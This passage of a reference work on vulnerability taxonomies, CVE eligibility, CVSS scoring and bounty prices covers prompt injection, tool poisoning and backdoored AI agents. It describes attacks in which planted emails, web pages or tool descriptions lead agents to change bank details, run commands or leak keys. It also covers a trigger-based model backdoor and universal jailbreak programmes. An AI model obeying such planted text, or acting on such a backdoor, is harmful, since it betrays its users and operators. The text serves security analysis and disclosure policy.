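| OWASP, agentic applications (2025) | Risks | No heading of its own | Agent goal hijacking; tool misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Poisoning of training data | AI agent tool invocation |
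| CWE (April 2026) | Builders' mistakes | None | CWE-1427, in some cases |

AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, has a heading for data poisoning but few records of any kind. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities in the whole database, none numbered later than 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases.

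### One attack, several headings

The invoice attack, in which a stranger's email makes an assistant change a firm's bank details, fits at least two entries on OWASP's main list. It is prompt injection because of how the instructions arrived, and excessive agency because the assistant could change the account without asking anyone. If the email had also made the assistant send out customer records, the attack would count as sensitive information disclosure too. Such overlaps are less of a problem in ATLAS, which lists attack techniques, since an attacker normally uses several in one attack.

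CWE classifies flaws by the underlying mistake, and people disagree about what that is. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, indirect prompt injection may need a different entry, because the root cause may be that the product trusted a third party's text at all. Organisations use CWE-1427 anyway. One record that CWE lists under it covers MoviePilot, an open-source media program with an agent that can run commands. Attackers reach the agent through web pages, search results and torrent descriptions. VulnCheck, the security company that wrote the record, gave CWE-1427 as the only cause. For a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix, the vulnerability database VulDB chose both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

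Under OWASP's list, a backdoored model on Hugging Face is both a supply chain risk and a case of data and model poisoning. The poisoning entry also covers malware that runs when a program loads a model. In one of the entry's scenarios, an attacker spreads misinformation through prompt injection, which requires no access to training data. A count of poisoning attacks based on this entry would therefore include some that never touched training data.

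### Whether a hijacked agent can have a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The definition does not require a faulty line of code. A small firm has probably never written down that strangers may not change its bank details, but that is plainly an implicit policy.

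Several other provisions favour assigning CVE numbers to flaws that let attackers hijack agents. An organisation that issues CVEs must not refuse one solely because the product uses AI. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a complete patch for prompt injection doesn't disqualify a flaw. A special tag marks flaws in products that run only as hosted services, so the missing version number in EchoLeak's record isn't disqualifying either. If the organisation still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards assigning a number.

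Some exclusions matter a good deal for agents. Vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available should not get CVE numbers. If the small firm had built its invoice assistant for its own use, the same attack would have no CVE, however much money the firm lost. Getting past a detection method known to be imperfect should not count as a vulnerability either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. Slipping a hostile email past a classifier therefore isn't a vulnerability by itself. GitHub could make the same argument about the encoding trick that hid stolen keys from its scanner. The argument would be harder to make about the keys that GitHub removed from one process but left in the parent process, because leaving them there looks like a specific mistake.

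A default setting whose security effects are surprising or poorly documented should count as a vulnerability, but an issuing organisation may excuse one that is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic's code review tool was an awkward case because Anthropic updated its warning about untrusted pull requests after Guan had reported the attack. The programme reworded these rules in August 2026, after Guan published, and doesn't apply changes retroactively.

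Another provision, which the August revision left unchanged, is more useful for judging Guan's findings. Under it, an issuing organisation "should" publish a flaw and assign it a number if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their own risk. By that test, all three of Guan's findings deserved a number, because anyone whose access keys might have leaked through a coding agent needed to replace them. The provision is only a recommendation, however, since only "must" is binding in these rules.

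The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If it declares its own flaw a vulnerability, others should accept that, which is why EchoLeak has a CVE without any argument. If the flaw is public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must direct another body to assign a number within a further 72 hours. A refusal like GitHub's can therefore be challenged, but someone has to request a number first.

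Third parties do assign CVE numbers. In August 2026, VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-75130 to a tool-poisoning flaw in Context7, which supplies coding agents with documentation through an MCP server. The flaw had been public for five months. An attacker could put instructions in a feature that let people customise what the server sent to the agent. An agent that made a routine request would then steal passwords and delete files.

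Prompt injection is possible because every agent depends on a model that can mistake data for instructions. The CVE rules have a test for flaws that products inherit from a shared technology. If there is a secure way to use the technology, each product that uses it insecurely must get its own CVE number. If there is no secure way, all the products must share one. Tight permissions and designs such as CaMeL protect some agents, so secure ways to use a model exist for at least some tasks. By this test, a product that ignores them should have its own number instead of sharing one CVE for prompt injection in general.

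### Whether a poisoned model can have one

The rules on malicious products are stricter. General-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, so an ordinary computer virus doesn't get a CVE. A product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count, for example through a backdoor or a supply chain compromise. The programme has done this for conventional software, assigning CVE-2024-3094 to the backdoor that an attacker added to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024.

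Whether a poisoned model gets a CVE identifier depends largely on how it was poisoned. A backdoored model that someone trains and uploads under an invented name is malicious from the start, so it looks more like a virus. A respected developer's model that someone poisoned through web comments or a contractor's work looks more like XZ Utils, a legitimate project that was backdoored. Even then, assigning an identifier is optional, and the developer would decide first.

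Whether poisoning counts as a vulnerability also depends on the attacker's aim. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's script, clearly gives someone more access to a computer. A model that has learned to prefer Citroën to Renault probably wouldn't qualify, because the rules advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact.

An issuing organisation also needs reasonable evidence that the flaw exists, which for a backdoor will usually mean knowing the trigger. The record should give the weakness type from CWE, but in April CWE had no obvious entry for poisoned data. Since August, issuing organisations have been able to leave the type out temporarily.

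The CVE rules are unclear about how to number flaws caused by a poisoned dataset. Under the rules, flaws that a vendor can fix independently should have different numbers. Cleaning a dataset doesn't fix the models already trained on it, and each developer would have to retrain separately. That suggests one number per affected model, and perhaps another for the dataset if it counts as a product.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

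NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs should almost never be assigned to models. Its reasoning is that a model is a static file of numbers, and the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads it, gives it input and acts on its output. In NVIDIA's view, a CVE proposed for a model usually describes a bug in that software, a supply chain problem such as a tampered file, or a statistical tendency such as memorising training data.

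The company proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. It answers no in almost every case, because any model that people can query freely is open to extraction, adversarial inputs and similar attacks, and a number would only repeat that.

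Its main analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents a little at a time through a badly written website. The database works as intended, and the fault is the website's. Similarly, if an application lets hostile text through to a model and acts on the result, the fault is the application's.

For hijacked agents, this mostly matches what vendors have done, which is usually to repair the software around the model. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because an application that passes an email to a model has no equivalent of a parameterised query and can only limit what happens after the model reads it.

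The test of whether a problem is specific to one model also assumes that models are about equally exposed, but Shaikh and Montaruli found that they are not when they tested models with poisoned tools. Users of a weak model would benefit from knowing about its weakness, but a CVE would be a clumsy way to tell them because no particular attack success rate separates a vulnerable model from a sound one. Publishing the rate for each model would be more informative.

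NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. Such a model may warrant a CVE because others can reproduce the compromise and the weights are a specific object that can be identified in a record. NVIDIA thinks, though, that checks on where data and models come from often handle the problem better. The exception is close to the CVE programme's own provision on modified products.

### The case for looking only at the harm

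Others think it doesn't matter where the cause lies. If a model hands over private files whenever its input contains a trigger, it has violated confidentiality, and users need a warning whether the cause is in Python code or in the weights. The programme's definition supports this reading because it includes behaviours. A CWE note on AI similarly describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour that can come from design, code, configuration or data.

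NVIDIA would reply that giving a vulnerability an identifier when there is no fix leaves users with nothing to do. That argument is fair for jailbreaks, which affect every model to some degree, but poor for a backdoored model that a company has downloaded, because the company can stop using it.

Palo Alto Networks wants the programme to cover both backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which goes well beyond NVIDIA's one exception. It says the programme has so far left out both, and argues that using an established system will be the fastest way to get new standards accepted. The provision on modified products makes the present scope slightly broader than Palo Alto Networks says, but the company is right about models that were malicious from the start, and probably about datasets.

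The CVE programme's AI Working Group was drafting a position on AI flaws, according to the CVE Board's (2025) minutes for 8 January. Later that month, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group had surveyed its members on which cases should receive a CVE number, with "surprisingly mixed results". By 1 October, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads models. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

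That is close to NVIDIA's view, but it describes where flaws usually occur and doesn't exclude models. It also means the group thought prompt injection could receive a CVE in at least some cases. The August 2026 revision of the rules added nothing specific to AI.

Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to decide for themselves which flaws receive CVE numbers. OpenAI (2025) set out a policy in November of that year for issuing them for its own products. It covers technical flaws, reported from outside, that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. A flaw that let an attacker hijack a Codex agent and leak a key would seem to qualify. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*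 (2026).

### How many AI flaws have numbers

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) gives the best count so far. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI itself. About 2,000 records (1.57%) concerned AI. Two thirds of those (1.05% of the total) were traditional supply-chain flaws. The rest, about 670 records (0.52% of the total), were adversarial attacks, a group that has grown since 2024.

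The programme records a small number of attacks on AI. The 0.52% covers many kinds of attack, including some unrelated to poisoning or tools. Maugeri sorted the adversarial records by NIST's taxonomy and found some categories underrepresented, which he attributes partly to limited research and reporting.

The true figure could be higher, because his system relied on the text of each record, and records can leave out the model's role, as Google's CVE for Gemini CLI does. Counts by type of weakness have the same problem. A copy of the catalogue from mid-November 2026 lists 29 CVEs under CWE-1427, compared with the 48,171 CVEs of all kinds that Infosecurity Magazine reports for 2025 alone. The 29 do not include Microsoft's Semantic Kernel flaw, which an attacker would exploit by planting instructions, because it is listed under code injection.

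### Working out a severity score

Several versions of CVSS are in use. Version 3.1 has a formula short enough to work through by hand, and MoviePilot is a good example because the attack is an ordinary indirect prompt injection. VulnCheck published its judgements with the record, and each judgement corresponds to a fixed number.

- The attacker can strike over the network: 0.85.
- The attack is not complex: 0.77.
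- The attacker needs no account: 0.85.
- A user has to do something: 0.62.

Multiplying these together, with a constant, gives a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case, because the attacker can run any command on the machine. High damage counts as 0.56, low as 0.22 and none as 0. The formula combines them so that several kinds of damage add less than their sum:

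impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] ≈ 5.87

The score is the total, 8.71, which CVSS always rounds up, giving 8.8 out of 10.

Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak depends on one more judgement, called scope. Scope changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach something that a different component is supposed to protect. If EchoLeak were simply a theft of data over the network, with no account and no click, it would score 7.5. With a change of scope, the formula uses a different expression for impact and multiplies the total by 1.08. For high damage to confidentiality and low damage to integrity, the combined damage is

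1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22) = 0.6568

and the rest follows:

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

Microsoft's score for EchoLeak assumes that the victim does nothing, but somebody had to ask Copilot a question before it fetched the hostile email. Somebody also has to use MoviePilot's agent before it reads a hostile web page, and VulnCheck counted that as user interaction. If Microsoft had done the same, EchoLeak would have scored 8.2, and its rating would have dropped from critical to high.

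Different scorers also reach different results on rather similar flaws. The records under CWE-1427 include these:

| Product | What the attacker could do | Scored by | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoviePilot | Run any command | VulnCheck | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run Python code without the user's consent | Amazon | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| GitLab | Run commands that appear to come from other users | GitLab | 7.3 | Not given |
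| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Influence the agent through files it loads into memory | VulDB | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| OpsTree REMS | Make a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions | VulnCheck | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The MoviePilot and DeepSeek-Reasonix vulnerabilities have the same ratings for ease of attack. Their scores differ by 2.5 points only because VulDB rated the damage as low, even though its record links to a write-up whose title mentions command execution.

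Amazon's flaw is rated high under CVSS 3.1 and critical under CVSS 4.0. Under version 3.1, Amazon marked the attack as complex. Version 4.0 splits complexity into two measures, and Amazon marked the attack as simple but dependent on conditions in the victim's set-up. Version 4.0 also replaced the short formula with a table of scores based on expert rankings, so readers can't check the score with a simple calculation.

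### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values. Rating MoviePilot's attack as high complexity would lower its score from 8.8 to 7.5, the largest reduction available whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand attempts. The record names the product but not the model it runs. An operator who replaced a weak model with a resistant one might cut the success rate a hundredfold without changing the score.

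Permissions cause a different difficulty, because the score is assigned to the product but an agent's owner decides what the agent can reach. If the small firm's email assistant can read private messages and rewrite bank details, an injected email scores 8.1. If the assistant can only draft replies that the owner reads before sending, the damage is slight and the score is 4.3. CVSS lets each company adjust a score for its own circumstances, which would handle this properly, but the company has to do the work itself, and an agent's permissions can change whenever somebody connects another tool.

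Severity scores fit backdoors worst. If the poisoned agent that Hu and colleagues built had a CVE, it would score 9.8, or 8.1 if the scorer counted waiting for the trigger as added attack complexity. The score would be the same whether the trigger was the ordinary file path, which set off the backdoor on 50.9% of tries in their largest model, or the rare string, which did so on 1.8%. It also wouldn't depend on how soon the trigger was likely to appear.

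CVSS version 3.1 lets scorers lower a score by up to 9% if nobody has shown a working exploit, which would bring 9.8 down to 9.0. This optional adjustment makes sense for a conventional flaw, which may turn out to be impractical to exploit, but it would be misleading for a backdoor, because the person who planted it has had a working exploit from the start.

### Other ways to rate AI flaws

CISA adds a separate, non-numerical assessment to many CVE records, using a method called SSVC. It records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or total control. CISA has assessed Context7 and four of the five flaws in the table, and in every case it judged that attackers could not automate the attack. That seems doubtful for agents that read public content, since one planted page can reach everyone whose agent opens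 it.

An OWASP project has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from the CVSS score and adds ratings for features of the agent, such as how independently it acts, what tools and memory it has, and how unpredictable it is. This would partly solve the problem of permissions, because a read-only assistant and one that can move money would get different ratings. But rating an agent as unpredictable is much cruder than measuring how often an attack works, which a vendor could report by stating the model it tested and the number of attempts and successes.

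In 2025, the CVE programme's AI Working Group gathered a sample of AI-related CVEs for joint work with the groups that maintain CWE and CVSS, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). Adoption of AI-specific measures looks limited so far. The CVE records for the hijacked agents above have CVSS scores, and most include CISA's assessment, but none has an AIVSS score or a success rate.

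## What bounties, brokers and insurers pay

A high severity score doesn't guarantee a large bounty. Anthropic rated Guan's attack on its code review tool 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. Companies now publish prices for attacks that turn an agent against its user, most with maximums between $7,500 and $30,000, so the common claim that nobody has priced these attacks is out of date. Almost nobody has priced training data poisoning.

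### What 264 vendors offered in 2025

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outside researchers. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner and collected policies up to August 2025. The sample includes model providers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as makers of chatbots, coding assistants and machine learning platforms.

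Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw, not even a security email address. About 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest only gave a contact address. Channels were rarest among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% of which had none. Companies use these platforms to train their own models, so a researcher who found a way to poison a customer's training data there would often have no official way to report it.

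Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, but the others didn't necessarily refuse reports of them. The policy of Cursor, a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws, yet the company had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code through its agent. Another 49 vendors whose policies didn't mention AI flaws took reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added OWASP's AI risks to their submission forms. A researcher could file a prompt injection there without knowing whether the vendor would accept it.

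Thirty-three programmes published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary price scale, nine offered more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. None of the nine offered more for an AI flaw than its top price for a conventional one.

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
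|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

One hijacked agent could fall under several of these headings. If a hostile email makes an assistant leak a customer's files, the researcher can report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data, and the second is less likely to be excluded. Piao and colleagues similarly conclude that vendors accept AI flaws most readily when the policy names the security property the attack breaks.

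The figures for poisoning rest on only seven mentions, so most of the 48 vendors that discussed AI flaws left it out. The study counted rules, not payments, so it can't show whether any of the six has paid for a poisoning report. Its earliest dates need some caution because it lists Asana, a maker of project management software, as accepting prompt injection reports in 2020, about two years before Willison coined the term.

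Several large bounty programmes have changed since August 2025. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among eight vendors that sent reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but seven months later OpenAI opened a paid programme for some of those problems.

### Google and OpenAI: payment for harm

Google set up a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It had previously handled many of them under a programme for abuse of its products. By the time of the change, it had paid a total of more than $430,000 for AI-related issues (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*).

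Google's new AI bug bounty rewards depend on the product and on what the attacker achieves, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products, including the Gemini apps and the AI features in Google Search. The maximum for the same attacks is $15,000 in standard products such as AI Studio. Reports of attacks that leak sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either group and up to $10,000 in most other products. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a maximum of $30,000, which probably includes bonuses.

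SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is outside Google's programme, while OODA Loop lists an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door as an example of what Google wants reported. The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for the result and not the technique. In that case, a researcher would earn nothing for showing only that Gemini obeyed a sentence planted in a web page, and would have to show that the sentence made it unlock the door or send the attacker a summary of somebody's email. Google also pays for reports of lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which seems to cover notes planted in an agent's memory.

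OpenAI's programme of March 2026 uses a similar test. It accepts reports in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers risks from MCP if researchers respect the terms of any outside service they test. Jailbreaks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, and to earn it a report must include clear recommendations for a fix.

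Unusually, OpenAI also requires that a hijack work at least 50% of the time. This spares its staff from repeating an attack hundreds of times to confirm a report. It also excludes attacks that would be worth a good deal to a criminal, such as a hijack that works on only one try in ten but can be sent to many companies, from this heading. OpenAI's list of eligible problems doesn't mention poisoned models, but if the same threshold applied to them, the rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model would fail and the file-path backdoor would just pass.

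### Microsoft: the price depends on the label

Microsoft runs one programme for the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers from $250 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. Prompt injection belongs to a type called inference manipulation, meaning attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. These are the amounts for the best reports:

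| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| SQL or command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

A poorly written report of a critical inference manipulation earns $2,000. Microsoft earlier classified a prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if it needs no action from the victim, and as important, a lower rating, if the victim has to click. If that rule still applies, an attack that needs a click earns half as much.

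Bounties for inference manipulation used to be much higher. In November 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a critical case and $12,000 for an important one. The programme's revision history lists award changes in January and May 2025 but doesn't show which lowered these bounties.

When a report fits several types, Microsoft pays the highest applicable amount. A prompt injection that ended with the attacker's code running on Microsoft's servers might therefore earn $30,000 as code injection. The model would make the same mistake as in an $8,000 case, and the harness's mistake would account for the extra $22,000. Microsoft doesn't pay for injections that affect only the person who types them. It refers flaws in OpenAI's models, which Copilot uses, to OpenAI.

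The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had its own programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a live hacking event. Microsoft again offered up to $30,000, but capped awards for inference manipulation and information disclosure at $8,000 each. EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could extract private data from the same product, would probably have fallen under one of these two types. Microsoft can pay more at its discretion.

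The event's rules excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely. If the small firm in the invoice example had built its assistant with Microsoft's tools and given it too many permissions, a researcher who reported the flaw would probably have earned nothing.

### 0DIN: an outside buyer

0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) belongs to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. It buys flaws in other companies' models and agents, which makes it the nearest thing in AI to an exploit broker, although it reports them to the vendor and eventually publishes them. Under the October 2026 terms, a researcher first submits a short abstract. Within three business days, 0DIN tells the researcher whether the flaw qualifies and gives a likely price range, and the researcher then decides whether to hand over the details. If two people submit the same serious flaw within a week, they share the payment.

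For agents and other applications, 0DIN pays only if a prompt injection leads to an unauthorised action. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for making an application read and disclose data it shouldn't. 0DIN rates unauthorised changes to data as medium to high, with maximum payments of $2,500 and $5,000 respectively. It rates running the attacker's commands as high to severe, and severe flaws can earn up to $15,000.

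0DIN only began to buy flaws in agents in March 2026. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, lists 29 eligible products, including coding agents, browsers and business software, and explains how the buyer judges a report:

- what the attack did, whether reading, writing or running commands
- how much damage followed, from private metadata to a full copy of a database
- how much the victim had to do
- how many products the attack affects.

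The highest payments go to attacks that run commands on several vendors' agents with no action by the victim. Attacks that require persuading someone to do something that looks legitimate, such as reviewing a proposed code change, earn less. 0DIN pays nothing if the victim has to paste the attacker's text into the agent.

Basing a payout on the number of affected products gives researchers a reason to look for weaknesses that many agents share, a reason that a vendor's own bounty doesn't provide. Tool poisoning would suit this kind of payout, since an attacker can offer the same poisoned tool description to any agent that supports MCP.

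### Programmes that pay for a technique

All of these programmes pay for a prompt injection because of its consequences, but a few companies pay well for a jailbreak method alone, even though the researcher harms nobody by using it.

Anthropic's ordinary vulnerability policy covers its infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers. The company has still paid for reports of hijacked agents under that policy, including reports from Guan and Meged. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many prompts. The researcher has to use it to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic supplies. Participants must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and keep their methods secret unless Anthropic agrees to publication.

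In a similar challenge in 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

Ordinary jailbreaks are much cheaper. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 and since March 2026 has required a technique to work on at least two kinds of forbidden content. Eddings gives the formula that 0DIN uses to score them:

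score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models affected, *R* how easily the technique adapts to other kinds of content, and *F* the quality of the forbidden answers. Each runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that affected half the vendors and half the models, adapted to everything and gave fairly good answers (*F* = 0.8) would score 7.4. The formula rewards a technique for its reach, which is sensible for jailbreaks, but 0DIN doesn't apply it to agents because answer quality has little to do with whether an agent deleted a file.

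### What poisoning is worth

Microsoft once had the clearest price for poisoning, with a November 2024 bounty table that offered up to $30,000 for a critical case. Its earlier severity classification had a category called model manipulation, which covered tampering with a model's training data, code or design. It rated poisoning as critical if the model made decisions or produced content for other users, and as low if only the attacker was affected. The entry cited a study by Carlini and colleagues that estimated the cost of buying expired domains.

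On 16 September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the table, saying the table had to match the current severity classification. Poisoning, which had carried the programme's top price less than a year earlier, therefore no longer had a listed price. Researchers could still submit reports under Microsoft's general award policy, which covers some findings that individual programmes exclude.

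Google also had rules for poisoning before it reorganised its programmes. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted both backdoors in Google's own models and manipulation of their training data, but only if the model's output was used to change a victim's account or data. A model taught to prefer Citroën to Renault would have earned nothing. The reward depended on impact and probability, where probability reflected what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice:

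| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Credit only |

An attack that first required getting documents into Google's training data might well have fallen in the bottom row, whatever damage the backdoor could do. It isn't clear whether the October 2025 programme still covers poisoning. SecurityWeek's list of eligible attacks doesn't name it, but a poisoned model that altered a victim's account could arguably qualify under the list's first item.

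That leaves 0DIN as the clearest current buyer. Its *Program Scope* sets a single price of $5,000 for content manipulation, a class that includes poisoning training data as well as steering a model into writing harmful code for its users.

The terms also limit who could collect the payment. The model must be in common use and of the latest generation, and the researcher must not have contributed to the flaw. Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor they demonstrated, as nearly all poisoning researchers do. On a plain reading, a researcher who did the same to a commercial model couldn't sell the result to 0DIN. The researcher would need to find a backdoor that somebody else had planted, without being told the trigger.

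### Phones, browsers and brokers

Vendors pay far more for the best attacks on phones and browsers. The amounts below are the highest published, and several programmes reserve the right to pay more.

| What the researcher shows | Buyer | Top price |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable Android attack | Google | $1,500,000 |
| Full chain of exploits for Chrome | Google | $250,000 |
| Universal jailbreak on biological questions | Anthropic | $35,000 |
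| Code injection in Copilot | Microsoft | $30,000 |
| AI attack that changes a victim's account or data | Google | $20,000 before bonuses |
| Prompt injection that runs commands | 0DIN | $15,000 |
| Prompt injection in Copilot, priced as such | Microsoft | $8,000 |
| Hijacked agent | OpenAI | $7,500 |
| Content manipulation, including poisoning | 0DIN | $5,000 |

Paganini (2026) reported the Android figure in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* in May 2026. It is 75 times Google's base price for an AI attack that changes a victim's data. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher who also defeats one of Chrome's main memory defences can earn a further $250,000. The phone and AI attacks don't take equal work, since a full attack on a phone usually needs several flaws that work together, while hijacking an AI application may need one well-written paragraph.

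Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties for all kinds of flaws in 2025. By October of that year, it had paid $430,000 for AI-related issues, equal to about 2.5% of the 2025 total, though some of that money was paid in earlier years.

Google cut many of its Chrome payments for conventional flaws in the same May 2026 revision, because AI tools now find so many of these flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software, stopped accepting new reports after AI-assisted researchers flooded it.

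Exploit brokers have offered more than vendors for some of the same targets. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, published a list offering $5 million to $7 million for exploits that break into iPhones, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million. Crowdfense's list predates most of the agents described in this reference. Brokers don't advertise everything they buy, so a public list doesn't show whether any of them buys ways to hijack agents.

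Hacking contests do pay for them. Besides the Microsoft 365 Copilot event, Microsoft has run a live event that paid a bonus multiplier for serious prompt injections. Pwn2Own, a long-running public contest, added an AI category in Berlin in May 2025. The category's first winner earned $20,000 for an exploit against Chroma, the database whose later flaw served as the baseline case. That exploit attacked conventional software that serves AI applications.

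### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers pay for losses, but many cyber policies were written before companies used AI agents. If a policy doesn't mention AI, payment depends on whether its general wording covers the incident, for instance whether a hijacked assistant counts as a "security failure". Some insurers have begun to add explicit terms, with some covering AI-related losses and others excluding them.

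Coalition, a cyber insurer, announced in March 2024 that it would extend its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. It also extended its cover for fraudulent payments to those made on instructions sent using deepfakes or other AI. Later that year, AXA XL announced an addition to its cyber policies for companies that develop their own generative AI, covering risks that include data poisoning. Microsoft still listed a bounty for data poisoning at the time.

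Other insurers have written exclusions, mostly outside cyber insurance. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professional firms, covering claims based on any use, deployment or development of AI. This would make it hard for a consultancy to claim if a client sued over the consultancy's hijacked agent.

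Coverage for the invoice attack would depend on the policy's exact wording. Coalition's extension for fraudulent payments was aimed at criminals who use AI to deceive a person, but in this attack a person deceives an AI system with an ordinary email. The people who lose money are the firm's customers, who approved the transfers themselves. A policyholder could argue that the assistant's mistake was a security failure caused by AI. The insurer could answer that every login was valid and that the owner had granted every permission.

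## Why the two classes are priced low or not at all

Published bounties for hijacking an agent mostly reach only the thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars, and hardly anyone offers money for a poisoned model. These low prices are not necessarily a mistake. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and is worth only the payoff somebody can expect from it. An attacker's payoff is whatever the flaw lets them steal, and a vendor's is the loss that a repair prevents.

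Buyers can estimate that payoff only when both sides agree on what is for sale, it is easy to check that it is real, the buyer would bear the loss if nobody acted, and the knowledge stays useful after the sale.

### How ordinary exploits meet the conditions

Even the trade in conventional exploits met these conditions poorly at first. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, tried to sell two of his own exploits and had some success with one. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), he lists what buyers want to know, including how many people run the program, whether the attacker needs a password, which versions the exploit works on and how reliably it works. The answers define the product fairly well but didn't settle its price. Estimates Miller collected for a flaw in Internet Explorer ranged from $5,000 to $250,000.

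Proving that an exploit worked was also awkward. If the seller described the flaw, the buyer might be able to find it without paying, and if the seller attacked the buyer's computer, the buyer might record the attack. Miller suggested that the two meet in person. The buyer would bring the software on disc and install it on the seller's computer, and the seller would attack that computer and then take it home. The exploit could also become worthless overnight if the vendor issued a patch.

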